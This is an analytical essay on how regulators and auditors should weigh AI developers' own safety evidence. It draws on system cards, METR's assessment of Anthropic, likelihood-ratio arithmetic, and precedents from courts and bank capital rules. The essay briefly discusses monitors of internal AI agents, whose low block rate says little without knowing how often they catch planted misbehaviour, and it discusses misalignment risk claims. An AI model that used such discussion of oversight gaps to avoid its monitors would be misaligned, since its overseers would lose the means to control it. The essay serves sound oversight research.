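# How regulators and auditors should weigh safety evidence supplied by AI developers

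## The evidence developers supply and the people who must judge it

Most of what outsiders know about the safety of an advanced AI system comes from the company that built it. The company designs the tests, runs them, keeps the records and writes the report, and it earns money if the system goes on sale. It is therefore an interested party, meaning that it gains or loses by the decision its evidence is meant to inform. Courts, financial auditors and drug regulators have dealt with evidence from interested parties for generations, but AI regulators and auditors are only starting to.

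The main difficulty for regulators and outside auditors is deciding how much weight to give a piece of evidence, meaning how far it should change their beliefs. They could apply a fixed discount, marking down everything from an interested source by the same amount. They could instead judge each item on its own features, treating the source's interest as one of them. Or they could give a claim more weight the more someone has checked it by means the developer does not control, such as repeating a test or inspecting original records. The choice among these approaches depends a good deal on what developers hand over.

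### What developers hand over

The most familiar piece of evidence is the system card, a long document that a developer publishes alongside a new model to explain how it tested the model and what it concluded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, draws three conclusions about catastrophic risk. The company treats the model as able to help make existing chemical or biological weapons (a level it calls CB-1) but not novel ones (CB-2). It reports that its internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in the pace of its own development work. It also rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model acting on aims its makers did not intend) as low.

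All three are judgments that go beyond the raw data. On CB-2, for instance, Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several weaknesses that had kept that model out of the higher level. To check this, an assessor would need the results for both models, the list of weaknesses, and an independent view of whether those weaknesses would stop a weapons programme.

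Developers also publish running measurements of themselves. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is an attempt to measure how much of the company's AI research its model Claude carries out. The index, published in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4 Claude "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and Anthropic derived the figure from internal records such as Slack messages. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that an agent built on Claude catalogued the 15,000 tasks behind the figure, so Claude helped to measure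 its own share of the work. Anthropic concedes that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is a risk and that no standard method exists, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. It is also unclear whether the company would rather overstate or understate the figure, since a high one might alarm a regulator but please an investor.

A safety case is more ambitious. It is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and oil rigs have long had to write them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is similar. Its argument on misalignment consists of eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims. Claim 3 is that severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour, and that the company has failed to notice, is "very unlikely". Four less strongly worded sub-claims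 support it, each based on a different line of evidence: the company's experience with earlier models ("unlikely"), its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial ("somewhat unlikely"), its review of how it trained the current models ("somewhat unlikely"), and its tests of their behaviour ("unlikely"). Combining these into "very unlikely" is reasonable if the four lines of evidence are fairly independent, but much less so if one mistake could undermine them all. An assessor can find this weak point because the company set out its argument claim by claim, which is the main advantage of the format.

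In financial auditing, a written representation is a formal statement by a company's management that certain facts are true, for example that management has given the auditor every relevant record. Under ISA 580, the international auditing standard on these statements, they are necessary evidence but never sufficient on their own. An AI developer might similarly declare that it has disclosed every dangerous-capability test it ran on a model. System cards already contain many looser statements of this type, such as what data the company trained on or which version it tested.

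### Why assessors cannot do without it

Developers have a stake in the safety evidence they supply, but regulators and auditors mostly cannot replace it with their own. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that evaluation requires data, logs and access to the model, and that frontier companies hold nearly all of these. They argue that those companies therefore largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, who pays, what the public sees and how to read the results. Anthropic states in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it ran most of the evaluations in-house, with outside testers contributing in particular areas.

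Outsiders can probe a product once it is on sale, but they learn little that way about unreleased models, training records, or what a company's AI agents do on its internal systems. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost wholly on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

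A recent case illustrates what access to a developer's internal data adds. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice the pace of the period from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 times in the system card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. METR calculated 1.9 from the company's benchmark index and said the figures differed because it had included models that Anthropic had not yet released, a correction that nobody without inside access could have made.

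METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could speed up other developers. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but defended them as the right trade-off. Readers without access must therefore take the assessment partly on trust. They are trusting METR rather than Anthropic, which is an improvement, though a smaller one than full publication would have brought.

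### Four ways the evidence can mislead

A developer can mislead an assessor without meaning to, through the design of the test, and this is perhaps more common than outright lying. Someone has to choose the model version, the questions and the number of attempts, and each choice can change the result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 contains a small example. A chart in the first version gave scores on the public test questions of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, and the company stated that the only ARC-AGI-1 questions it had trained the model on were the public training ones. On 24 November 2025 it corrected the statement, because the training data had also included the public test questions, and replaced the chart with one showing scores on a semi-private set that was not in the training data. ARC-AGI-1 measures ability and has no direct bearing on safety,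 and Anthropic published the correction itself. Still, a test on training material measures memory along with skill, and a reader without the training records had little chance of catching the error.

Selective reporting means giving true results and leaving out less favourable ones. A mild form only emphasises the favourable results. The safety summary on Anthropic's launch page, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), leads with the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit. In the system card published the same day, Anthropic also reported that when Opus 5.5 worked as an agent without the safeguards it has in commercial use, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. Both results are public and the launch page refers readers to the card, so Anthropic concealed neither.

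A gap between a public document and a private one is more serious. METR read the public and non-public versions of Anthropic's August risk report, along with other internal data, and judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic may have withheld material for commercial reasons, not to look safer than it was, which matters in deciding whether to blame the company, but the public version would have misled readers just as much. Even careful readers are least able to detect this kind of distortion because, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing*, they can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld its negative findings.

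A developer can disclose all its results and still interpret them too favourably. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safeguards could plan and run a simulated influence campaign. The score fell within the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (scores bunch near the top, so the test no longer separates strong models from stronger ones) and because its targets were simulated people. Both objections are sound, but the second applied before anyone saw the score, so an assessor would want to know whether Anthropic would also have called a low score inconclusive. If it would have taken a low score as reassurance, it was discounting the test only when the result was unfavourable.

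Honest readers can also disagree about the same numbers. METR attributed around 80% of Anthropic's speed-up to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. By the simplest arithmetic, using the 1.9 figure, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, which is below the 2× that Anthropic's September card had ruled out. METR also had later data than the card did, so the two documents do not directly conflict. Yet thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that, on her reading, Anthropic seems to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. A threshold that depends on words like "sustained" and "attributable" leaves a good deal to the judgment of whoever applies it.

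A developer could also fabricate evidence by reporting results that never happened or happened differently. In 2013 the American subsidiary of the drug maker Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to charges that included making false statements to the Food and Drug Administration about the dates of its stability tests, which establish how long a drug stays usable. The company had run some of the tests weeks or months after the dates it reported. Because the documents were consistent with each other, inspectors needed the original laboratory records to detect the deception. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for AI audits. Only the highest would rule out major deception, and they do not consider that level feasible yet.

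### Admissibility, weight and burden of proof

People arguing about developer evidence often conflate questions that lawyers treat separately. Admissibility is whether the decision-maker may consider an item at all. Weight is how much an admitted item should count. The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence leaves the matter open, and the standard of proof determines how sure the decision-maker has to be.

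METR's work at Anthropic shows how an evaluator can admit a developer's evidence while giving it little weight. In informal Slack polls, employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, a figure that also appears in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR reported the polls, which a rule barring interested testimony would have excluded, but let them change its estimate very little. It treated them as very weak evidence because staff had answered with little effort and because a faster individual does not make a company faster by the same factor.

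The burden of proof matters most when results are inconclusive, as with the influence-campaign test. If a regulator requires the developer to show that its model is below the manipulation threshold, an inconclusive result counts against release. If the regulator must instead show that the model is above the threshold, the same result, given the same weight, does not prevent release. Developers sometimes take on part of the burden voluntarily. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 but admitted some uncertainty, and it kept the previous model's biological safeguards on the version for general sale.

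### What one passed test is worth

Weight can be given a number. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. For the claim that a model is safe and the evidence that it passed a test:

likelihood ratio = (chance that a safe model passes) ÷ (chance that an unsafe model passes)

If a model has a 20% chance of being unsafe before testing, and safe models pass the test 95% of the time and unsafe ones 10% of the time, then a pass lowers the chance that the model is unsafe to about 2.6%. Out of 1,000 such models, 800 are safe and 760 of those pass, while 200 are unsafe and 20 of those pass, so 20 of the 780 models that pass are unsafe. The same result follows from the likelihood ratio of a pass, which is 95 ÷ 10, or 9.5. Multiplying the initial 4 to 1 odds of safety by 9.5 gives 38 to 1, which is a 1 in 39 chance that the model is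 unsafe.

The reasoning so far assumes that the test is sound and the pass is honest. Each of the four distortions affects the same two percentages, mainly by making an unsafe model more likely to end up with a pass. The first row below repeats the example just given, and the other rows use invented numbers to show how the distortions work.

| What lies behind the reported pass | Unsafe model gets a pass | Safe model gets a pass | Likelihood ratio | Chance the model is unsafe |
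|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest pass on a sound test | 10% | 95% | 9.5 | 2.6% |
| Test design: a test that misses half of unsafe models | 50% | 95% | 1.9 | 11.6% |
| Selective reporting: up to three independent runs, and only a pass gets out | 27.1% | 99.99% | 3.7 | 6.3% |
| Interpretation: the developer explains away half of all failures | 55% | 97.5% | 1.8 | 12.4% |
| Fabrication: the developer reports a pass whatever happens | 100% | 100% | 1 | 20% |

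In the last row, the report carries no information about the model, so the assessor is back at the 20% they started with. The report itself does not make the model more likely to be unsafe, though discovering that it was fabricated could.

The ratio also explains why some impressive figures deserve little weight. Anthropic said publicly that a monitor checks every action its internal agents take, and that in August 2026 the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, according to Mint. A figure that low could come from well-behaved agents or from badly behaved agents whose monitor misses most of what they do. Until an assessor knows how often the monitor catches deliberately planted misbehaviour, the figure is about equally likely under either explanation, and the ratio stays near 1.

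Pieces of evidence multiply in strength only to the extent that they are independent. A second, independent pass on an equally good test would lower the 2.6% to about 0.3%, but a second pass on a test with the same blind spot might barely change it. Judging how independent the four supports for Claim 3 in Anthropic's risk report are requires knowing how the company ran each piece of work.

An assessor cannot learn from any of this where the 20% comes from or what the true pass rates are for a real test. Usually nobody knows those rates well, and the developer, who knows them best, has a stake in the result.

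### Who has to judge it now

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers already in force. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model, including its source code. The Act does not specify how far the Commission should trust the evidence a developer submits.

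American law varies by state, and most of it starts later. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents. It also places an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois went further with SB 315, which became law in July 2026. From 2028, it requires large frontier developers to undergo an annual audit by an independent third party, according to Kalkar and colleagues' survey of the legislation. California's SB 813, from September 2026, creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. The state's Government Operations Agency will grant the designation to bodies that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods, but SB 813 does not require developers to hire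 one. A companion measure, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

According to the Associated Press, six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would break no law. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress from July 2026, would require licensed verification organisations to assess large frontier developers every six months.

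Until the state audit duties begin, much of the close outside scrutiny in the United States happens by invitation and on terms the developer has agreed to. Under its terms with Anthropic, METR could disclose that the company had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, but it could not publish the redacted material.

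## The case for a fixed discount

With a fixed discount, a regulator decides how far to trust a developer's evidence before reading it. It might announce that favourable results from an interested source will count half as much as the same results from a disinterested one.

A developer that wants to sell a model gains from results that make it look safe, so its errors and judgment calls will probably overstate safety more often than they understate it. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, makes this case about AI companies. She compares them with the tobacco industry, which spent decades funding research that cast doubt on the harms of smoking, and cites reports that Meta may have submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a benchmark while releasing a different one. Researchers have found a link between funding and favourable conclusions in several industries, including in drug trials.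 Hiscott accepts that the tobacco parallel has limits, since some AI leaders openly stress the dangers of their own products, and she proposes independent research institutes and disclosure duties rather than a discount. But if developers' evidence does tend to overstate safety, a regulator that takes it at face value will repeatedly judge models to be safer than they are.

A discount set in advance corrects for bias without requiring the assessor to find it in each report, where it is very hard to see. Suppose a developer resolves 60% of its evenly balanced judgment calls in its own favour. A system card with ten such calls would typically contain six favourable ones, but a neutral developer would produce six or more about 38% of the time. Each call will also come with a plausible reason. Over 400 calls, the same 60% rate would yield about 240 favourable ones, which a neutral developer would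 almost never reach, but an assessor reading one report never sees 400 calls.

A rule is also easy to apply, because the assessor only needs to know who produced the evidence. Developers can work out in advance how much evidence they will need. An official who applies a published number has little to negotiate over, while one who judges each item afresh can expect the developer's experts to contest every judgment. Supporters therefore claim that a rule is hard to influence through lobbying, though the recent history of bank regulation only partly supports this.

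### What form the rule can take

The bluntest rule is exclusion, under which the assessor ignores evidence from interested parties. Under a numerical reduction, the assessor counts the evidence but gives it less weight. Under a second-source requirement, the assessor gives the developer's result no weight until a disinterested party has produced its own evidence. Under a stricter threshold, the assessor takes the evidence at face value but demands a lower level of risk than it would if the evidence came from a disinterested source.

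The table applies each rule to the example of the passed test, in which the model had a 20% chance of being unsafe before the test and an honest pass had a likelihood ratio of 9.5. The thresholds in the last row are invented.

| Rule | Likelihood ratio of the developer's pass | Chance the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| No discount | 9.5 | 2.6% |
| Exclusion | 1 | 20% |
| Numerical reduction (half the logarithm) | 3.1 | 7.5% |
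| Second source required | 1 until an outside test is in, then 9.5 | 20%, then 0.3% if the model also passes an equally good, independent outside test |
| Stricter threshold | 9.5 | 2.6%, but the regulator demands 1% instead of 5% |

Excluding developers' evidence would leave an AI regulator with very little, because only developers hold much of it. Requiring a second source works well if outsiders have enough access to run a serious test, but otherwise amounts to exclusion. The numerical reduction instead gives the developer's evidence some weight while still correcting for its source.

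### Halving the weight of a passed test

The reduction in the table comes from a simple formula:

discounted likelihood ratio = (likelihood ratio)<sup>k</sup>

The regulator picks k between 0 and 1. At k = 1 the evidence keeps its full weight, and at k = 0 the ratio becomes 1, which excludes the evidence. At k = ½ the formula halves the logarithm of the ratio, which is the same as replacing the ratio with its square root, so 9.5 becomes about 3.1. Multiplying the initial 4 to 1 odds of safety by this reduced ratio gives about 12.3 to 1, or a 7.5% chance that the model is unsafe.

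The discount should halve the logarithm because halving the ratio itself can turn a pass into evidence that the model is dangerous. A weak test might have a ratio of 1.5, and half of that is 0.75, which would count against the model. Halving the logarithm gives a ratio of about 1.2, which is still mildly reassuring. It also gives "half the weight" a clear meaning, because two independent passes reported by the developer count for exactly as much as one from a disinterested tester.

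The formula doesn't determine the value of k. One way to judge the choice of ½ is to compare its effect with the distortions worked through earlier. Selective reporting of up to three runs cut the ratio to 3.7, a badly designed test cut it to 1.9, and a generous reading of failures cut it to 1.8. The discounted ratio of 3.1 would be slightly too low for the first case and too high for the other two. Those figures were invented too, but supporters of a discount need only show that ½ is usually closer to the truth than 1.

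A developer can also use the rule to calculate how strong its evidence must be. Suppose the regulator allows release when the chance that a model is unsafe is 5% or lower, or odds of safety of at least 19 to 1. If the odds start at 4 to 1, evidence at full weight needs a likelihood ratio of 4.75, and evidence at half weight needs the square of that, about 22.6. If safe models pass 95% of the time, the developer must find a test that no more than about 4.2% of unsafe models would pass, or supply several independent tests.

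The discount should apply only to results that favour the developer. In the running example, 90% of unsafe models and 5% of safe ones fail the test, so a reported failure raises the chance that the model is unsafe from 20% to about 82%. If the regulator halved the weight of all developer evidence, the same report would raise it to only about 51%, because the regulator would be discounting a company's admission of a problem as heavily as its claims of safety. To apply the discount correctly, the regulator has to know which results the developer would have preferred.

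### Precedents in court

From the sixteenth century, English common law courts barred the parties to a case from giving sworn testimony, and about a century later they extended the bar to anyone else with a stake in the outcome, according to a column by the attorney Virginia Hammerle in Legal Talk Texas. The bar protected the court from deception and kept the party from "sliding into perjury". It lasted roughly two centuries, until nineteenth-century reformers abolished it. It also deprived courts of important evidence, since the people with the most to gain from a lawsuit are often the ones who know what happened.

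Courts in continental Europe discounted evidence numerically from the thirteenth century into the eighteenth. Under the Roman-canon law of proof, a judge generally needed a confession or two eyewitnesses to convict someone of a serious crime. One eyewitness counted as half a proof, and jurists assigned smaller fractions to weaker evidence. The system thus combined a numerical discount with a requirement for a second source. The fractions depended more on the type of evidence than on the witness's interest, so the system is a precedent for numerical discounts, but not for applying them to interested parties. It also had a flaw that any numerical rule for AI would need to avoid. Voltaire complained in the 1760s that the court at Toulouse counted hearsay as a quarter or an eighth of a proof, so eight repetitions of one baseless rumour could add up to a full proof. Five safety tests that all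 miss the same problem could add up in the same way, whatever discount the regulator applied to each.

The best-known modern example is footnote 17 of *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008), the case in which the US Supreme Court overturned $2.5 billion in punitive damages for the Exxon Valdez oil spill. The footnote lists several studies in which researchers gave the same hypothetical case to many mock juries to see how predictable such awards were. The Court then wrote, in a passage that *Exxon-tainted research* reproduces, that Exxon had paid for some of this work and that "we decline to rely on it". The Court gave no other reason and found no fault with the studies' methods.

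Exxon's earlier use of research it had paid for helps explain the court's caution. Grist's *Academics Up in Arms Over Exxon-Funded Research* reports that after the spill Exxon hired at least nine academics, who published 13 papers, and that when the company cited such articles in its 1997 appeal, it did not mention having paid for them. A rule about funding works only if the court knows who funded the research, so an AI regulator that adopted one would also have to make developers disclose which outside researchers they pay.

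It is unclear how much the footnote achieved. The Court reached a conclusion that the excluded studies supported, and critics quoted in the ABA Journal's *Footnote 17 in Exxon Decision Gets Dissed and Dissected* say that Justice David Souter, who wrote the opinion, adopted the studies' approach while disclaiming them. Epstein and Clarke (2010), in *Academic Integrity and Legal Scholarship in the Wake of Exxon Shipping*, argue that courts should never judge research solely by who paid for it, and should instead assess its reliability, validity and transparency with help from empirically trained scholars. A defender of the footnote could reply that judges can apply a funding rule in a minute, but few could find the flaw in a well-made study, even with help.

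### Banks that estimate their own risk

Bank capital rules are the fullest modern example of a fixed discount, and there is data on their results. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from shareholders and absorbs losses first. Regulators require more of it from banks that take more risk, but large banks may estimate much of that risk with their own models. Raising capital is expensive, so a bank gains by reporting low risk, just as an AI developer gains by reporting that its model is safe.

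The discount for trading risk was a multiplier. Under rules that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the international standard-setter, issued in 1996, a bank reported its ten-day value-at-risk, a loss that it expected to exceed only 1% of the time. The regulator multiplied that figure by three, so a bank that reported $100 million needed $300 million of capital, however good its reputation. The multiplier also covered honest errors in the models, so only part of it was a discount for self-interest.

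A back-test then counted the days, called exceptions, when losses exceeded the bank's reported one-day value-at-risk. A bank with four or fewer exceptions in a year was in the green zone, and its multiplier stayed at 3. Five to nine exceptions put it in the yellow zone, where the multiplier rose, and ten or more put it in the red zone, where the multiplier reached 4.

The back-test could not reliably distinguish accurate models from inaccurate ones. If days are independent, a bank with an accurate model has about an 11% chance of five or more exceptions in a 250-day year by chance. A bank that understates its risk, so that losses exceed its reported figure on two days in 100 instead of one, has about a 44% chance of staying in the green zone.

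Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, used the same exceptions to test whether banks deliberately under-reported their risk. They collected 497 quarterly observations on 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. An honest bank should have about 0.63 exceptions a quarter however much risk it takes, and only the accuracy of its reports should change that number. The researchers compared each bank with itself over time and allowed for shocks that hit all banks at once. They found that banks reported less accurately when they had less capital and could less easily afford to hold more. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, compared with an average of 0.54 exceptions a quarter across the sample.

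Weak banks may simply have had models that got worse at bad moments. To test this, the researchers compared banks on either side of the boundary between the green and yellow zones. Those just above it had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as those just below. A bank in the yellow zone already bore much of the burden of extra scrutiny, so it had less to lose from another exception, but crossing the boundary was unlikely to make its models suddenly worse. Exceptions tend to cluster, which could explain some of the gap, but the main result held when the researchers controlled for earlier exceptions. An AI regulator that increased its discount in steps might face the same problem with developers that had already lost its trust.

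The averages also complicate the case for a constant multiplier, because any single multiplier would have been too strict from 2002 to 2006 or too lax during the financial crisis, from 2007 to 2009. Banks averaged only 0.09 exceptions a quarter in the first period, far fewer than an accurate model would produce, which suggests that they were overstating their risk. In the second period, they averaged 1.52.

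For loans, banks could gain even more by using their own estimates. The first Basel agreement, in 1988, sorted loans into broad groups with fixed capital requirements. From 2007, the second agreement let banks estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, and a lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studies this change in Germany, where 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample applied to use their own models. Those banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, as supervisors approved each model. So two banks could be lending to the same firm and estimating its chance of default at the same time, while only one bank's estimate affected how much capital it needed.

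For the same firm in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower. Banks also charged higher interest on those loans, which suggests that they understood the risk better than their reports implied. The size of the understatement varied enormously with how safe the borrower appeared, as the researchers' figures for unsecured lending show:

| Reported chance of default within a year | Actual default rate ÷ reported rate | Capital per €100 lent, using reported rates | Capital per €100 lent, using actual rates |
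|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.9 | €6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.9 | €7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.7 | €9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.5 | €14.3 |

The banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more, if the rules had used actual default rates. This strongly supports correcting self-reported risk by some rule, but a flat correction would be crude. A uniform 76% surcharge would have raised the right total, but it would have required too little capital on the apparently safest loans (€3.3 per €100 instead of €6.1) and too much on the riskiest (€23.8 instead of €14.3).

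Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud. One innocent explanation is that the bank with the most optimistic model tends to win the customer, so optimistic estimates accumulate without anyone manipulating the numbers. Depositors are no safer when the optimism is innocent, and a fixed rule spares the regulator from having to establish anyone's motives. Supervisors had examined these models and still approved them. The researchers suggest this happened partly because supervisors had hundreds of models to check and assessed them one at a time, with too little data on each to reveal a pattern that was clear across the whole credit register.

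Among other changes, the Basel Committee responded in 2017 with an output floor. A bank that calculates its capital requirement with its own models must still meet at least 72.5% of what the regulators' standard method would require. If the standard method gives €100 million and the bank's model gives €60 million, the requirement is €72.5 million. If the model gives €80 million, the requirement is €80 million. The floor therefore limits how much a bank can gain from a very favourable claim without affecting moderate ones.

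An AI regulator could similarly start from a default estimate of the risk for a class of models and let a developer's own evidence reduce it only so far. With a default of 20% and the banks' ratio, unchecked developer evidence could not bring the estimate below 14.5%. But the bank floor works because regulators have their own standard method to compare against. Nobody has a comparable method for advanced AI models, and until someone develops one, the default would be largely a guess.

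### Where the floor stands in 2026

The Basel Committee (2025) reported in October that the output floor was in effect in around 80% of its 27 member jurisdictions. Many are phasing it in. Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2026), the summary of a seminar for regulators and bankers, reports that the EU has applied the floor since January 2025 with transitional relief, and that the UK will start on 1 January 2027 and plans to reach the full floor in 2030.

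*Europe’s next chore* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that American regulators, by contrast, rejected the output floor in new capital proposals published in March 2026, which left the EU with awkward choices of its own. The proposals also lack a deadline, according to *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026). Even so, *Banking Groups Push to Reduce Basel Proposal Capital Charges* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that five trade groups called in June for changes to reduce the remaining capital charges.

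The EU may now soften its version of the output floor. The European Commission published a report on the competitiveness of EU banks in July 2026, and EU RegCORE expects legislation in the first quarter of 2027 (*The European Commission’s Report On Banking Competitiveness*, 2026). Of the options for the floor, making the transitional relief permanent would produce the largest cut by 2033, according to *Rewriting the output floor* (2026).

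Fixed rules can also be lobbied. At the seminar, one regulator blamed differences between countries' capital rules largely on lobbying by major international banks. A single bank can't persuade its supervisor to waive the 72.5% floor, but banks together can press lawmakers to change it for everyone. An industry speaker at the same event wanted the EU to neutralise the floor's effect on low-risk mortgages and on loans to investment-grade companies, meaning those with strong credit ratings. In the German data, banks had understated risk the most on loans to the companies that appeared safest. Still, lobbying over a general rule tends to happen in consultations and legislatures, where opponents can answer it, while pressure on an official judging a single case usually stays private.

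### How an honest developer can earn relief

The obvious objection to a fixed discount is that it punishes honest developers for the conduct of others. A company that ran a sound test and reported it truthfully would still have its likelihood ratio cut from 9.5 to 3.1, and its model would not be approved under a 5% limit. In the earlier batch of 1,000, the 760 safe models that passed would have to wait along with the 20 unsafe ones.

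Defenders of the rule reply that a developer can regain some or all of the discounted weight by letting outsiders check its work. If an evaluator inspected the original test records and found them complete, the regulator might raise k from ½ to ¾, which would lower the chance that the model is unsafe from 7.5% to about 4.4%, within the limit. If the evaluator repeated the test independently and the model passed, the repeat would count in full and the chance would fall to 2.6% or lower. An honest developer can expect to gain from such checks, while one that has hidden its failures has good reason to avoid them.

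German banks had to earn their relief in a similar way. To use its own model for a group of loans, a bank had to show that it had relied on the model internally for at least three years, and then pass a supervisor's examination. The understatement that Behn and colleagues measured occurred despite these checks. It was worst on loans that banks made after the reform, for which the supervisor had no track record to examine. Relief that an AI developer earns on one model should therefore not carry over automatically to the next. A regulator might also want to cap the total relief, as the output floor does.

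Earning relief also costs money, which favours large companies. Only the biggest German banks could justify the expense of building models and getting them approved, and they then increased their lending by about 9% relative to the banks that stayed on the standard method. Unless the regulator pays for some of the checks, a small AI developer with an equally safe model could likewise face the full discount because it can't afford the audit that would remove it.

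## The case for judging each piece of evidence on its merits

Under case-by-case assessment, a developer's interest in the outcome is a good reason to look harder at how it designed the test and how fully it reported the results, but that interest does not show that its claim is false. A small developer that can't afford an audit would do better under this approach, because the assessor would read its work closely.

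### What a uniform discount misses

A developer's interest in the result can weaken a reported pass as evidence only by changing how often safe and unsafe models are reported to pass, for example by leading the company to pick an easy test or hide a failed run. An assessor who has read the test plan and the full log of runs, and found neither problem, has already accounted for much of that possible influence. Giving the pass less weight because of who paid for the test would then count the same concern twice.

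A uniform discount also treats careful and careless work alike. Suppose a careful developer reports that its model passed the sound test from the earlier example, which leaves a 2.6% chance that the model is unsafe. A careless developer reports a pass on the test that misses half of all unsafe models, which leaves an 11.6% chance. If the regulator assumes both tests are sound and halves the weight of both reports, it will estimate a 7.5% chance for each model. It would then block both models under a 5% limit and approve both under a 10% limit, and no limit would let it approve only the safer one.

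The discount could still be right on average. If half of all developers were careful and half were careless in this way, the ratio for a pass from an unknown developer would be about 3.2, close to the 3.1 that the discount produces. But the regulator would give too little weight to passes from careful developers and too much to passes from careless ones.

A regulator that discounts only developers' evidence also assumes that their critics have nothing at stake. A rival company gains when a regulator delays a competitor's launch. An academic can publish a surprising flaw more easily than a confirmation that a system works as described, and a campaign group raises money partly by reporting dangers. Discounting developers alone therefore favours their critics. If the regulator discounts everyone with an interest, it will have little evidence left at full weight. It will also have to decide whose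 interest is worse, which takes the kind of judgment the rule was supposed to replace.

### Bentham and the end of the witness bar

On similar grounds, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, in *The Works, Volume VI* (1843), attacked the old rule barring testimony from witnesses with a financial stake in the verdict. He argued that excluding a witness guarantees that the court loses any truth he could have told, while admitting him does harm only if he misleads the court. A judge who knows about the witness's stake is already on guard against that. The rule also ignored other motives, so it kept out a stranger who stood to gain a few shillings but let in a party's devoted brother. Bentham concluded that a witness's stake should affect how much a court believes him, but never whether it hears him.

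Bentham also opposed binding rules about how much weight to give evidence. He thought any such rule would cover some evidence it should not and miss some that it should (Twining, 2019, *Bentham's Theory of Evidence*). He proposed giving judges "cautionary instructions" instead, which were non-binding advice on matters such as the effect of money on testimony. He also wanted the party offering a piece of evidence to declare that it believed the evidence, much as a company's management does in a written representation, and the courts to record the cases in which they had admitted suspicious evidence.

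Parliament removed the bar on interested witnesses in stages. The *Civil Procedure Act, 1833* (Irish Statute Book) was a cautious first step. It admitted witnesses whose only interest was that the verdict might be used for or against them in a later case, and it removed that interest by forbidding such use.

The UK Parliament's *Evidence Act 1843* went much further. Its preamble said that the people deciding a case should have full information and judge for themselves how far to believe each witness. The Act let most witnesses with an interest in the case testify, but still barred the parties and their spouses. In 1851 *An Act to amend the Law of Evidence* let the parties testify too, except for defendants in criminal cases, who could not do so until 1898. Twining cautions against giving Bentham too much credit, because a mixture of social, political and intellectual pressures drove the reforms.

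American states stopped excluding interested witnesses at different times. In 1847 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court still called the exclusion the "universal judgment of civilized nations", four years after England had largely abandoned it. Connecticut let parties testify from 1848, and Illinois followed in 1867.

### Courts that refused an automatic discount

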